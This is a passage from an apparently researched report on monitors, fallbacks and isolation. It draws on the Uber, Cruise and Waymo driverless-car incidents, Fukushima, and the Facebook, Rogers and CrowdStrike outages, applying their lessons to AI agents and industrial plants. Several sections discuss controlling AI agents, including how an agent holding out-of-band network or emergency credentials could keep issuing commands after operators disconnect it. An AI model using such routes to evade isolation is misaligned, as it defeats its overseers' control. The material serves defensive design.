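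The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could brake harder. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, and estimated that this system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. That is only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but in 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo designed the pedestrian function. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

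The Volvo system was off because it deactivated automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was necessary because both systems had radars on the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. The companies had solved both problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the engineers set rules for which braking command takes priority.

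Under the one-way dependency, a car loses its authority to drive when its monitor is off. In Uber's car, starting the primary system turned off the independent monitor, which left the human supervisor as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

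Uber had also weakened its supervision by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one in autumn 2017. A camera filmed the supervisor throughout the drive, but managers rarely watched the recordings, so the camera captured her inattention without leading anyone to correct it. The NTSB also cites research showing that people get worse at noticing automation failures as those failures become rarer. A safeguard that relies on a person's attention may therefore weaken as the system it guards becomes more reliable.

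### San Francisco, 2023: the fallback moved the car

The second failure involved a minimal risk manoeuvre that worked as designed but was based on a misreading of the crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned: a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a review of its dealings with regulators by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

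The collision was harder to avoid than what happened next. The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds earlier, just as she landed in its lane, to avoid her, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision. After a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, the car was supposed to drive to the outermost lane and stop. Just before the impact, the lidars that served the collision detector detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and started moving again about 0.05 seconds later, with her underneath.

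The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the response to a side impact should have left it where it was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. If the software had identified the collision type correctly, or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still. Instead it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed her legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

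A much simpler check ended the manoeuvre. The left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and 5.8 seconds after the collision the accumulated difference triggered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later. It might otherwise have gone much further, because Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet or a full block while searching for a stopping place. The wheel check did not depend on how the software interpreted the crash, so the misinterpretation could not disable it.

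A fallback that moves a car is safe only if nobody is under or against it, and Cruise's sequence did not confirm this before the car moved. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A safer rule would keep a car still after any collision until someone or something has checked around and beneath it. This rule would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, and it would need an exception for places where staying still is dangerous, such as a level crossing.

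Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona could not have intervened in time. They received data from the car within seconds of the collision. According to notes from the company's internal review, one of them said that "you could see and hear the bumps", though Quinn Emanuel could not interview the assistants to confirm this. Even an assistant who understood the video at once would have had less than two seconds before the car moved again.

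### What Cruise showed the regulators

The taxi's cameras recorded the dragging, but Cruise was slow to retrieve the recording and then presented it badly. Within minutes of the crash, staff had a 14-second clip that ended before the car moved off again. The full video was on the car, and staff could not start copying it until the police let them take the car away. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until the rest of the car's data finished uploading at 6:28 a.m.

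An engineer sooner worked out what had happened, and at 3:45 a.m. he told colleagues that, according to data from the remote assistance centre, the car had moved forward after the impact, probably with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met regulators and city officials later that day.

In those meetings, Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". The video lasted 45 seconds, had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, only one of which showed the dragging. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the initial meetings with its regulators. One of the two employees who briefed the mayor's office said she didn't know about the dragging and didn't notice it while the video played.

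The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, received the full video within hours. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after its communications staff knew otherwise.

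Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm did not interview any regulators and could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024) recounts that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24% of its workforce.

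A written statement that the car had dragged the woman for 20 feet, sent with the recording, would have prevented most of this dispute. Tamper-evident logging would not have prevented it, since nobody altered the original recording. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior safety officer or engineer approve every crash report, and that Cruise file corrections as it learns more.

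### San Francisco, 2025: many cars asked for help at once

There can also be too few remote supervisors, even if they are attentive and well informed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo, which ran driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation of a choice from a human, and the blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in already congested streets.

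San Francisco supervisors later held a hearing on the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars had obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so the overload that had stopped the cars also delayed the crews trying to get them moved.

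This can happen to a team that looks well staffed. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a minute and supports a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once every 20 minutes on an ordinary evening. The team then receives an average of 50 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, that number varies by about √50, or 7, from minute to minute, so the team would almost never receive more than 100 in a minute.

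In a blackout the cars no longer ask independently. Suppose each moving car now needs help every 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which makes 300 requests a minute while the whole fleet is moving. The backlog at first grows by 200 a minute. It then levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If M is the number of cars still moving, each sends 0.3 requests a minute, and the backlog is stable when requests match answers:

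0.3 × M = 100, so M = 333

The other 667 cars are standing still. At 100 answers a minute, each waits 6 minutes and 40 seconds, then drives for just over three minutes before it has to stop and send another request.

| Requests per minute with all cars moving | Answers per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | Very few | Very short |
| 300 | 100 | 667 | 6 min 40 s |
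| 300 | 200 | 333 | 1 min 40 s |
| 150 | 100 | 333 | 3 min 20 s |

Even twice the staff would leave a third of the fleet stationary. As with the two monitoring channels that share a power supply, the margin was comfortable only if failures were independent, and a single event caused many at once.

The calculation also ignores where the cars are. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observes that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free particular cars first. It warns that this may be difficult if a company treats each car as independent. Answering requests in the order they arrive has a similar weakness, because a car outside a fire station gets no priority over one on a quiet side street.

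Waymo eventually directed its whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports. It also announced a software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether this is safe depends partly on how often the human answer differed from what the car would have done, which can't be determined from the count of 7,000 crossings.

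Another remedy is to let one human decision cover many cars. A supervisor who confirms that the signals in a district are dark could answer hundreds of requests at once. Cars also need a fallback for when no answer comes, such as leaving the junction and parking after 30 seconds. A car that has hit nothing and is only waiting for confirmation about a dark signal can usually clear the junction safely. Cruise's taxi needed a different rule, to stay still, because it had just hit someone and could not locate her.

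### What vehicle rules require

When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, the United States had no mandatory federal standard for automated driving systems. NHTSA's guidance covered 12 safety topics, including fallback and data recording, but companies could choose whether to submit an assessment. Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition, but had no process for verifying this. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise filed reports under this order after the 2023 crash, and Smith notes that its 30-day report did mention the dragging.

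On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. A UN Regulation normally enters into force some months after the vote and applies only in countries that have accepted it, while a Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law.

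The UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the final draft, contains requirements for fallback and specifications for recording data with a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD). Delegates amended both shortly before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the DSSAD and the rules on monitoring cars in service should give public authorities much better access to data.

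The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test their cars virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report on them after they go on sale, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

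How much protection this gives will depend on what assessors ask for. Cruise's taxi had a fallback and an excellent recording, so checking that both existed would not have exposed the problem. An assessor would have had to ask what the fallback manoeuvre does when the software is wrong about the position of a person the car has just hit. For a fleet like Waymo's, the safety case would also have to cover the remote centre and how many cars might call it in the same minute.

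## Monitors that failed with what they watched: Fukushima, Facebook and CrowdStrike

Cruise's taxi kept recording throughout its crash, so investigators could later see what had happened. But at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, at Facebook in 2021 and at the many companies using CrowdStrike's security software in 2024, a single event disabled both a system and the tools people needed to observe or repair it. Isolating an AI also removes a large component suddenly, and it can expose the same design errors.

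### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: cooling and instruments lost together

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck off Japan's east coast, and the three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling, and its operators need to know whether water covers the fuel. *Fukushima Daiichi* (Clayton and Poore, 2014), a study of the plant's instruments, reports that the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, but that diesel generators started and the emergency systems worked as designed.

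About 40 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 15 metres high reached the site. Water flooded the turbine buildings and knocked out generators, batteries and many of the panels that distribute their power. Unit 1 lost its alternating current (AC), which drives large equipment such as pumps. It also lost its direct current (DC), which comes from batteries and runs instruments and controls when AC fails. TEPCO, the plant's owner, reports that the loss of DC shut down cooling systems designed to run without AC.

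TEPCO had added air-cooled generators at Units 2, 4 and 6 in case its other generators failed. Those at Units 2 and 4 apparently survived the tsunami, but the crew could not use them because the electrical rooms they fed were flooded. The one at Unit 6 kept running, and because its connection stayed dry, it could power both Unit 6 and Unit 5, which kept their monitoring and cooling.

Unit 1 also had an *isolation condenser*, which cools a reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of water, condenses and flows back down by gravity. The condenser's pipes carried radioactive steam out of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a broken pipe could release the steam. A circuit closed valves in the pipes if it detected a break. The designers made it close them if it lost power too, because it could then no longer check for breaks.

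The valves were set to close when the flood cut the power, even without a broken pipe. The Science Council of Japan (SCJ, 2017) estimates that they closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls closing by default "fail-dangerous" in these conditions, and argues that the crew would soon have had the situation under control if the condenser had kept running. The order in which the circuits failed probably mattered, because motors drive these valves and a valve stays where it is when its motor loses power.

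A similar default had done no harm less than an hour earlier. In the IAEA's timeline, the loss of grid power closed the main steam valves at 14:48, which cut the reactor off from its normal cooling. Pressure rose, and the isolation condenser started automatically at 14:52. Closing the main steam valves was safe because there was still another way to cool the reactor, but Unit 1 had no working alternative when the condenser's own valves closed.

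The operators could not easily tell that this had happened. The control room had lost its lights and most of its displays, and the indicators for the condenser's valves worked only intermittently. Some gauges in the reactor building needed no electricity because they used pressure to bend a curved tube that moved a needle, but to read them, operators had to walk into a dark building where radiation was rising.

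The crew also connected batteries in series to make the 24 volts that the electronic sensors needed. The Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the Japanese government's inquiry, explains that this produced a signal from a sensor even when its display had no power. Someone could measure the signal with a hand-held tester behind the control panel and convert it into a pressure or a water level.

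### The gauge that read too high

The water-level readings were still wrong after power returned. The gauge compares the pressure of two columns of water. One is the *reference leg*, a pipe that should stay full to a fixed height. The other connects to the reactor near the bottom of the fuel, so its pressure falls as the reactor loses water. A larger difference between the two pressures means a lower water level.

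On Unit 1, a difference of 1.06 kilopascals (kPa) meant that the water stood 5 metres above the top of the fuel, and 78.53 kPa meant 3 metres below it, at the bottom of the fuel. Each kPa therefore represents about 10 centimetres of water. The Investigation Committee gives an example in which the reference leg should press with 90 kPa and the reactor side presses with 60. On Unit 1's scale:

correct difference = 90 − 60 = 30 kPa, or 2.0 m above the fuel

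If evaporation lowers the pressure of the reference leg to 80 kPa:

measured difference = 80 − 60 = 20 kPa, or 3.0 m above the fuel

The water in the gauge's reference leg evaporates when the containment gets hot or the pressure in the reactor drops, which is also when the fuel is most likely to be losing its water. If the leg loses a metre of water, the reading rises by a metre even though the level in the reactor has not changed. The Committee concluded that the gauge could read several metres too high.

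At 21:19 that evening, the crew got a water level reading of 200 mm above the top of the fuel. By 22:35 the reading had risen to 590 mm, although the crew had no working way to add water. Anyone who trusted the gauge would have concluded that water covered the fuel and that the condenser might still be working. At about the same time, workers detected radiation in the reactor building, which was a reason to doubt the gauge. At 02:30, the two level gauges disagreed by 800 mm.

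On 12 March, both gauges settled at about 1,700 mm below the top of the fuel, one shortly after midday and the other four hours later. The Committee calculated that a gauge would show about 1,850 mm below the top of the fuel, whatever the reactor contained, if the water in both pipes had evaporated as far back as the containment wall. The gauges' agreement, which looked like independent confirmation, may therefore have come from the same fault. The real level may have been below the bottom of the fuel. A hydrogen explosion damaged the reactor building that afternoon.

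The Committee thought it unlikely that the electronic sensors themselves had failed. Sensors of this kind had passed a test that included 38 days in steam at up to 100°C. As with the plugged tube described earlier, the electronics could work correctly while their readings no longer reflected conditions in the reactor. The pressure gauge used the same reference leg, but the same fault could lower its reading by at most 90 kPa, just over 1% of the 6.9 MPa the crew read at 20:50. Designers who know how each instrument can fail can tell operators which one to trust.

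The idea of instruments that survive an accident predates 2011. Clayton and Poore describe a Finnish utility that had planned them after research in the early 1990s. The instruments had to withstand accident conditions, work for 24 hours without AC power and have redundant channels. Their electronics had to be outside the containment and their displays near an emergency exit. In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to install reliable level gauges in their spent fuel pools. The gauges had to have connections for power sources independent of the plant's AC and DC systems. The order did not cover gauges inside reactors. In 2016, the American standard for accident monitoring, IEEE 497, added a category for instruments that operators need after fuel damage.

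### Facebook, 2021: every name server withdrew at once

Facebook's data centres communicate over the company's own global fibre-optic network, called the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, staff issued a command that was meant to assess the backbone's capacity but took down all its connections. An audit tool that checks such commands should have stopped this one, but it had a bug, according to Facebook (2021). The company has not published the command or the bug, and it declined to add anything when asked by Communications of the ACM.

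A safeguard caused the next failure. Facebook's smaller sites run *name servers*, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. These servers announce their location to the rest of the internet, and they withdraw the announcement if they cannot reach the data centres. If a cable to one site breaks, this directs users to a healthy site. On 4 October every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements and no one could find them, even though they were still running.

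Engineers could not reach the equipment through the main network, and many of their diagnostic tools had failed because they depended on the name servers. The out-of-band network meant for this situation was also down. Facebook does not explain why, so outsiders cannot tell whether that network shared cables, name servers or something else with the backbone.

The company had to send people to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and Facebook had chosen routers and servers that are hard to alter even with physical access. Facebook considers the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. The outage lasted about six hours by common estimates and more than seven according to ThousandEyes' *facebook outage analysis*.

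Outside observers could see the failure while Facebook's engineers were struggling to reach their equipment. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes how Cloudflare's staff saw Facebook's domain names stop working and its addresses become unreachable. An outside monitor shares almost nothing with the system it watches and can quickly confirm that an outage is real, but it cannot find the cause because the logs are inside that system.

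Facebook was better prepared for the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all traffic could have overloaded electrical equipment and crashed services again. Engineers had practised gradual restarts in "storm" drills, in which they take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. But they had never simulated the loss of the backbone, a drill that would have tested the out-of-band network.

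### Rogers, 2022: repair crews without phones

Nine months later, a similar dependency prolonged an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff upgrading the network deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. The routers had no overload limit, so they crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, found that the network used to manage the routers depended on those same routers.

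Remote staff therefore lost access to the equipment, and the operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most employees also used Rogers phones. Almost five hours into the outage, the company was still sending competitors' SIM cards to its remote sites so that staff could talk to each other.

Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause, partly because engineers could not read the routers' error logs at first. They had also made several changes that night and first tried to undo the wrong one. About an hour after the crash, the company's technology chief warned two competitors about possible cyberattacks. Without the logs, staff had little evidence to tell an attack from their own mistake.

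Rogers' radio towers kept transmitting during the outage, so many customers' phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to a competitor for emergency calls. The signal showed that a tower had power but not that a call could get through, just as a monitor can keep sending a heartbeat after it has stopped observing.

The company's risk check had also become less strict. Rogers originally rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating after each successful phase. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval. The earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was weak evidence that deleting this filter was safe.

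### CrowdStrike, 2024: a security monitor that stopped its host

In the third case, the monitor itself caused the failure. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can detect every program that starts and block harmful ones. Windows can close an ordinary program that reads memory it should not, but if the same error occurs in the kernel, Windows halts the whole machine, because carrying on could damage data.

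CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules in small files, so it can respond to new attacks without replacing the software. In February 2024 it introduced a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20.

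The mismatch remained hidden for about five months. All the early rules, including those in the automated tests, accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for that input. The program that validates new rules had approved this one because it also expected 21 inputs. When Falcon applied the rule, it read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

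Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike issued a corrected file after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines crashed again on restarting, before they could download it. Falcon's kernel component loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early, and the faulty file was still on the disk.

Technicians therefore had to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed that machine's recovery key. A company that stored its keys on a server running Falcon had to repair that server first. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update.

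A check that the 21st input existed would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one within a week. It also began testing each input with specific values, releasing rules to small groups of machines first, and letting customers choose when to install them. Microsoft has since given Windows 11 a recovery mode that can download a fix when a machine repeatedly fails to start. In 2025, Microsoft and security companies began testing a way to run the companies' products outside the kernel. A monitor outside the kernel is less likely to stop the machine if it crashes, but it may have access to less data and be easier for malware to turn off.

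### Defaults that point the wrong way

Three of these failures began or grew worse when a component did what its designers intended.

| Component | Response to a fault | Fault that the designers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation condenser valves | Close | A broken steam pipe | The whole unit lost power |
| Facebook's name servers | Withdraw from the internet | One site loses its connection | Every site lost its connection |
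| Windows kernel | Halt the machine | A rare error that a restart clears | A file on the disk repeated the error at each start |

Each response makes sense when the fault is local and the rest of the system is healthy. To test a design, an engineer can list what each component does when it loses power, a signal or a readable set of rules. The engineer can then assume that every copy does this at once, and check what could still cool the reactor, answer the users or restart the machine.

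Reversing the default is not always the solution, because if the condenser's valves stayed open on a loss of power, a pipe that really had broken would release radioactive steam. Designers have to compare the likelihood and harm of wrongly closing the valves with those of wrongly leaving them open, and give operators a way to correct the default that works without the lost power or signal. Name servers are easier to improve. Facebook could keep a few sites visible whatever their health checks showed, although this would send some users to a site that could not serve them.

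A fault in one CrowdStrike detection rule stopped both the protected machine and its monitoring. If an AI agent's monitor receives a rule it cannot read, it should reject that rule, keep its last working set of rules and alert someone. If it has no working set left, the one-way dependency requires the agent to stop, but the recording should continue.

### Dependencies missing from the list

The other error is failing to record a shared dependency. TEPCO had extra generators but connected them through rooms that could flood. Facebook's diagnostic tools depended on the name servers, and Rogers' repair crews depended on the network they were repairing. Redundancy calculations omit such links because they include only the shared causes that someone has thought of. Rogers' management network always failed when the central routers did, so for that failure the β in the common-cause formula was effectively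 1.

A useful list of dependencies covers everything that people responding to a failure would need: electricity, a network, working DNS and logins, a way to talk to each other, the logs, and access to the building. For each item, the team asks whether it would still work if the primary system disappeared, and what it depends on. A backup phone would still work, but responders couldn't look up numbers on it if its contact list were stored on the company's failed servers.

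Such lists are never complete, so they do not replace the disconnection test described earlier. A tabletop discussion can only test the dependencies that participants remember. Rogers held drills before 2022, but Xona Partners found that the drills had not exposed the lack of backup phones and connections.

A real disconnection may cause the outage it is meant to prevent. Facebook limits that risk by starting with one service and moving up to a region. A company that relies on an AI system could likewise start with a single site.

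### What separation costs

Four kinds of separation would have prevented or shortened these failures.

| What to separate | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries or a generator, with their own wiring and panels in another place | Space, maintenance and regular tests |
| Network | Dedicated routers and a connection from another company | Duplicate equipment and another route for attackers |
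| Identity | Emergency logins and keys that work without the main login system | More credentials to guard |
| Updates | Release to a small group first, with a pause before the next | Slower protection against new attacks |

Separate power also runs out. Unit 3 at Fukushima kept its DC power after the tsunami, but only for about a day. A monitor's battery therefore has to last until someone can bring a replacement, which may take longer if the disaster has also blocked the roads.

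Rogers built a management network with its own routers and bought connections from other companies for its operations centre and other important sites. Xona Partners considers this separation essential and recommends adding satellite links. A management network carries little data, so it can be much smaller than the one it manages. Separating two full customer networks costs far more. Rogers, in evidence to Canada's Competition Tribunal, put the cost of splitting the central network for its mobile customers from the one for its home and business customers at $286 million. Xona Partners says many large operators still share one central network between the two, and describes the split as a trade-off between resilience, cost and complexity.

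An out-of-band network can also weaken the isolation of an AI agent. The network is designed to reach every important device, so an agent with a password for it could keep sending commands after an operator had disconnected the agent from the main network. Emergency logins carry the same risk. The agent should have no access to either, and staff should receive an alert whenever anyone uses them.

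Staged updates put fewer machines at risk but make the others wait. Suppose CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that later crashed, and waited two hours. It discovered and replaced the file in 78 minutes, so about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But 99% of customers would get each new rule at least two hours later, including rules against attacks already in progress. A site with two redundant monitors can ease this trade-off by updating one immediately and the other a day later, so that a faulty update cannot disable both on the same day.

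### A proposal to keep AI away from the management network

Network companies now want AI systems to repair faults in their equipment, but an AI doing this could cut off the engineers who supervise it. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026) proposes rules to prevent this. It is a draft proposal, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and both expiry dates printed in this one, 29 August and 25 September 2026, have passed.

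The draft covers a program, called the agent, that runs on a router or has direct control of one. The agent collects measurements, looks for anomalies and asks an external language model what to do. The model can only advise. The agent must compare each suggestion with a fixed list of permitted actions, save the current settings, make the change and measure again. If the router's condition has not improved, the agent reverses the change and calls a human. By default it may make at most five changes an hour.

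The draft puts protecting the management network above everything else, including the model's advice. The agent may never change the connections engineers use to reach the router, or the router's login and access settings. It also may not change routing policy, so it could not have deleted the filter whose removal caused the Rogers outage.

The draft also adopts much of the one-way dependency. The agent may make changes only while all its parts are working. If it cannot reach the language model or any human, it stops making changes but keeps monitoring. Operators can also pause its repairs without stopping its monitoring. If two critical routing problems appear at once, the agent has to wait, because its changes could interfere with the network's own recovery.

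Some of the draft's defaults would fail the tests above. If the agent cannot write to its permanent log, it has to stop both making changes and looking for anomalies, so a full disk could prevent alarms that the agent could still have sent. The emergency stop shuts down the whole agent, including its monitoring, so an operator who used it during an incident would need a separate monitor to see what the router did next. The draft recommends that companies consider copying the audit trail to another machine, but does not require it.

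The agent can also fail to protect a connection that engineers need. It protects only connections whose names contain terms such as "mgmt" or "loopback" and those an operator has listed. If engineers reach a router through an ordinary customer connection that nobody listed, the agent may switch that connection off as part of a permitted repair. Before the Rogers outage, the company's management network ran over its central routers, so protecting only the connections labelled for management would not have been enough.

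## Running an industrial plant with its networks and AI cut off

*Operational technology* (OT) consists of the computers and devices that measure and control physical processes, such as the controllers that open valves in a refinery. Companies once kept OT off the internet. They later connected it to office networks, partly so that staff could monitor it remotely and vendors could support it, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

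Because of those connections, an attack somewhere else can stop a plant. In 2021, intruders broke into the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the East Coast was short of fuel for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the case as an example of how closely IT and OT depend on each other.

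*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes where plants usually run AI. Models that predict faults tend to run close to the machines, in local controllers or supervisory software. Large language models tend to run on the business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant. If an operator cuts the plant off from the business network, a language model there stops receiving plant data, but a small model inside a controller may keep working.

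### Preparing to disconnect

*CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the joint guide mentioned earlier, explains how to prepare for isolation. In the guide, "must" means best practice, not a legal duty, and iTnews reports that the Directorate has no power to enforce it.

A water company following the guide would first identify the smallest set of systems it needs to deliver water, such as pumps, chlorine dosing and the network between them. It would then list the customers that other people depend on, such as hospitals and military bases, and set a target for how much water they must get each day. Next it would group its systems by how vital and how exposed they are, and map every connection to the vital ones, including those staff rarely think about, such as a vendor's emergency login or a radio link to a distant pump. For each connection,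 it would record who owns it, what it carries and how long the service can do without it.

The company then builds the points where it can disconnect. The guide distinguishes *physical separation*, in which two networks share no active equipment, from *isolation*, the ability to disconnect one network and keep it running. Isolation requires separation first. If the pumps and the offices share a network switch, turning off the switch to stop an attacker in the offices also cuts the pumps' communications.

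Many companies instead use software settings to divide shared equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate considers this minimally effective and accepts it only as a temporary measure, because an attacker who gains control of the equipment can change the settings. Distant pumping stations may have to use a telephone company's lines, which the plant's operator should treat as hostile and encrypt with dedicated devices. Encryption stops others from reading or altering the messages, but the station still needs a plan for when the line fails.

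The last step is to plan how to isolate in stages, which the guide illustrates with a fictional electricity transmission company. The first two columns of the table below summarise that example, and the third adds what the people monitoring the grid could lose at each stage.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What monitoring may lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to OT for remote workers | Experts who watch from home |
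| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Staff who watch from office desks |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | Cloud dashboards, emailed alarms and any AI on the business network |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to the OT of other companies | Some readings from neighbouring grids |
| 5 | Every remaining link | All readings from outside the vital systems |

The company should decide in advance what triggers each stage. Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the Australian agency, told iTnews that full isolation is "probably the last measure of resilience". But monitoring gets harder from stage 1 onwards, because somebody on site has to be able to interpret an odd reading without calling an expert who can see the same screen.

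The agency recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together. If the water company disconnects only the pumps, they may pass the test because they still get a service from the treatment works, which is still connected. Staff should also keep a printed copy of the plan, since they wouldn't be able to open a file on the office network.

There is little public evidence on how well such plans work in a crisis. iTnews points to Ukraine, where engineers manually isolated substations during Russian attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016. They were improvising, so their success is better evidence for isolation itself than for this way of preparing for it.

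### Services the plant borrows from the office

A plant with its own cables can still depend on the office network for services that people rarely think of as part of the process. The table lists the main services in the guide and a typical result of losing each one.

| Shared service | What can happen after the cut |
|---|---|
| Identity | Operators cannot log in to their own screens |
| Names and addresses | Programs cannot find each other, and restarted computers get no network address |
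| Time | Clocks drift apart |
| Certificates | Devices reject each other once their digital credentials expire |
| Storage and virtual machines | Plant software stops because its disk or host computer is in the office |
| Backups and documents | Staff cannot find the settings and software they need for repairs |

Some of these failures appear only after weeks. Suppose the plant's computers took the time from the internet, and each clock gains or loses up to 20 seconds per million:

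drift per day = 86,400 × 0.00002 = 1.7 s

drift in 90 days = about 156 s

If one clock runs fast and another slow, they are more than five minutes apart after 90 days. Kerberos, the login protocol in Microsoft's Active Directory, rejects requests by default when the clocks differ by more than five minutes, so the plant could pass a one-day isolation test and staff could still be locked out in the third month. Long before that, the logs would put events in the wrong order. A valve might appear to have opened before the alarm that caused someone to open it. A time server inside the plant prevents both problems, even if its own time is slightly wrong, because all the computers then agree.

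The plant also depends on outside people and supplies. In a crisis, many operators will want the same fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders at once. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to check in advance what priority their contracts give them and to arrange emergency communications.

### Checking that the isolation holds

Throughout the isolation, staff have to keep looking for connections that should no longer exist. The guide describes three ways to do this.

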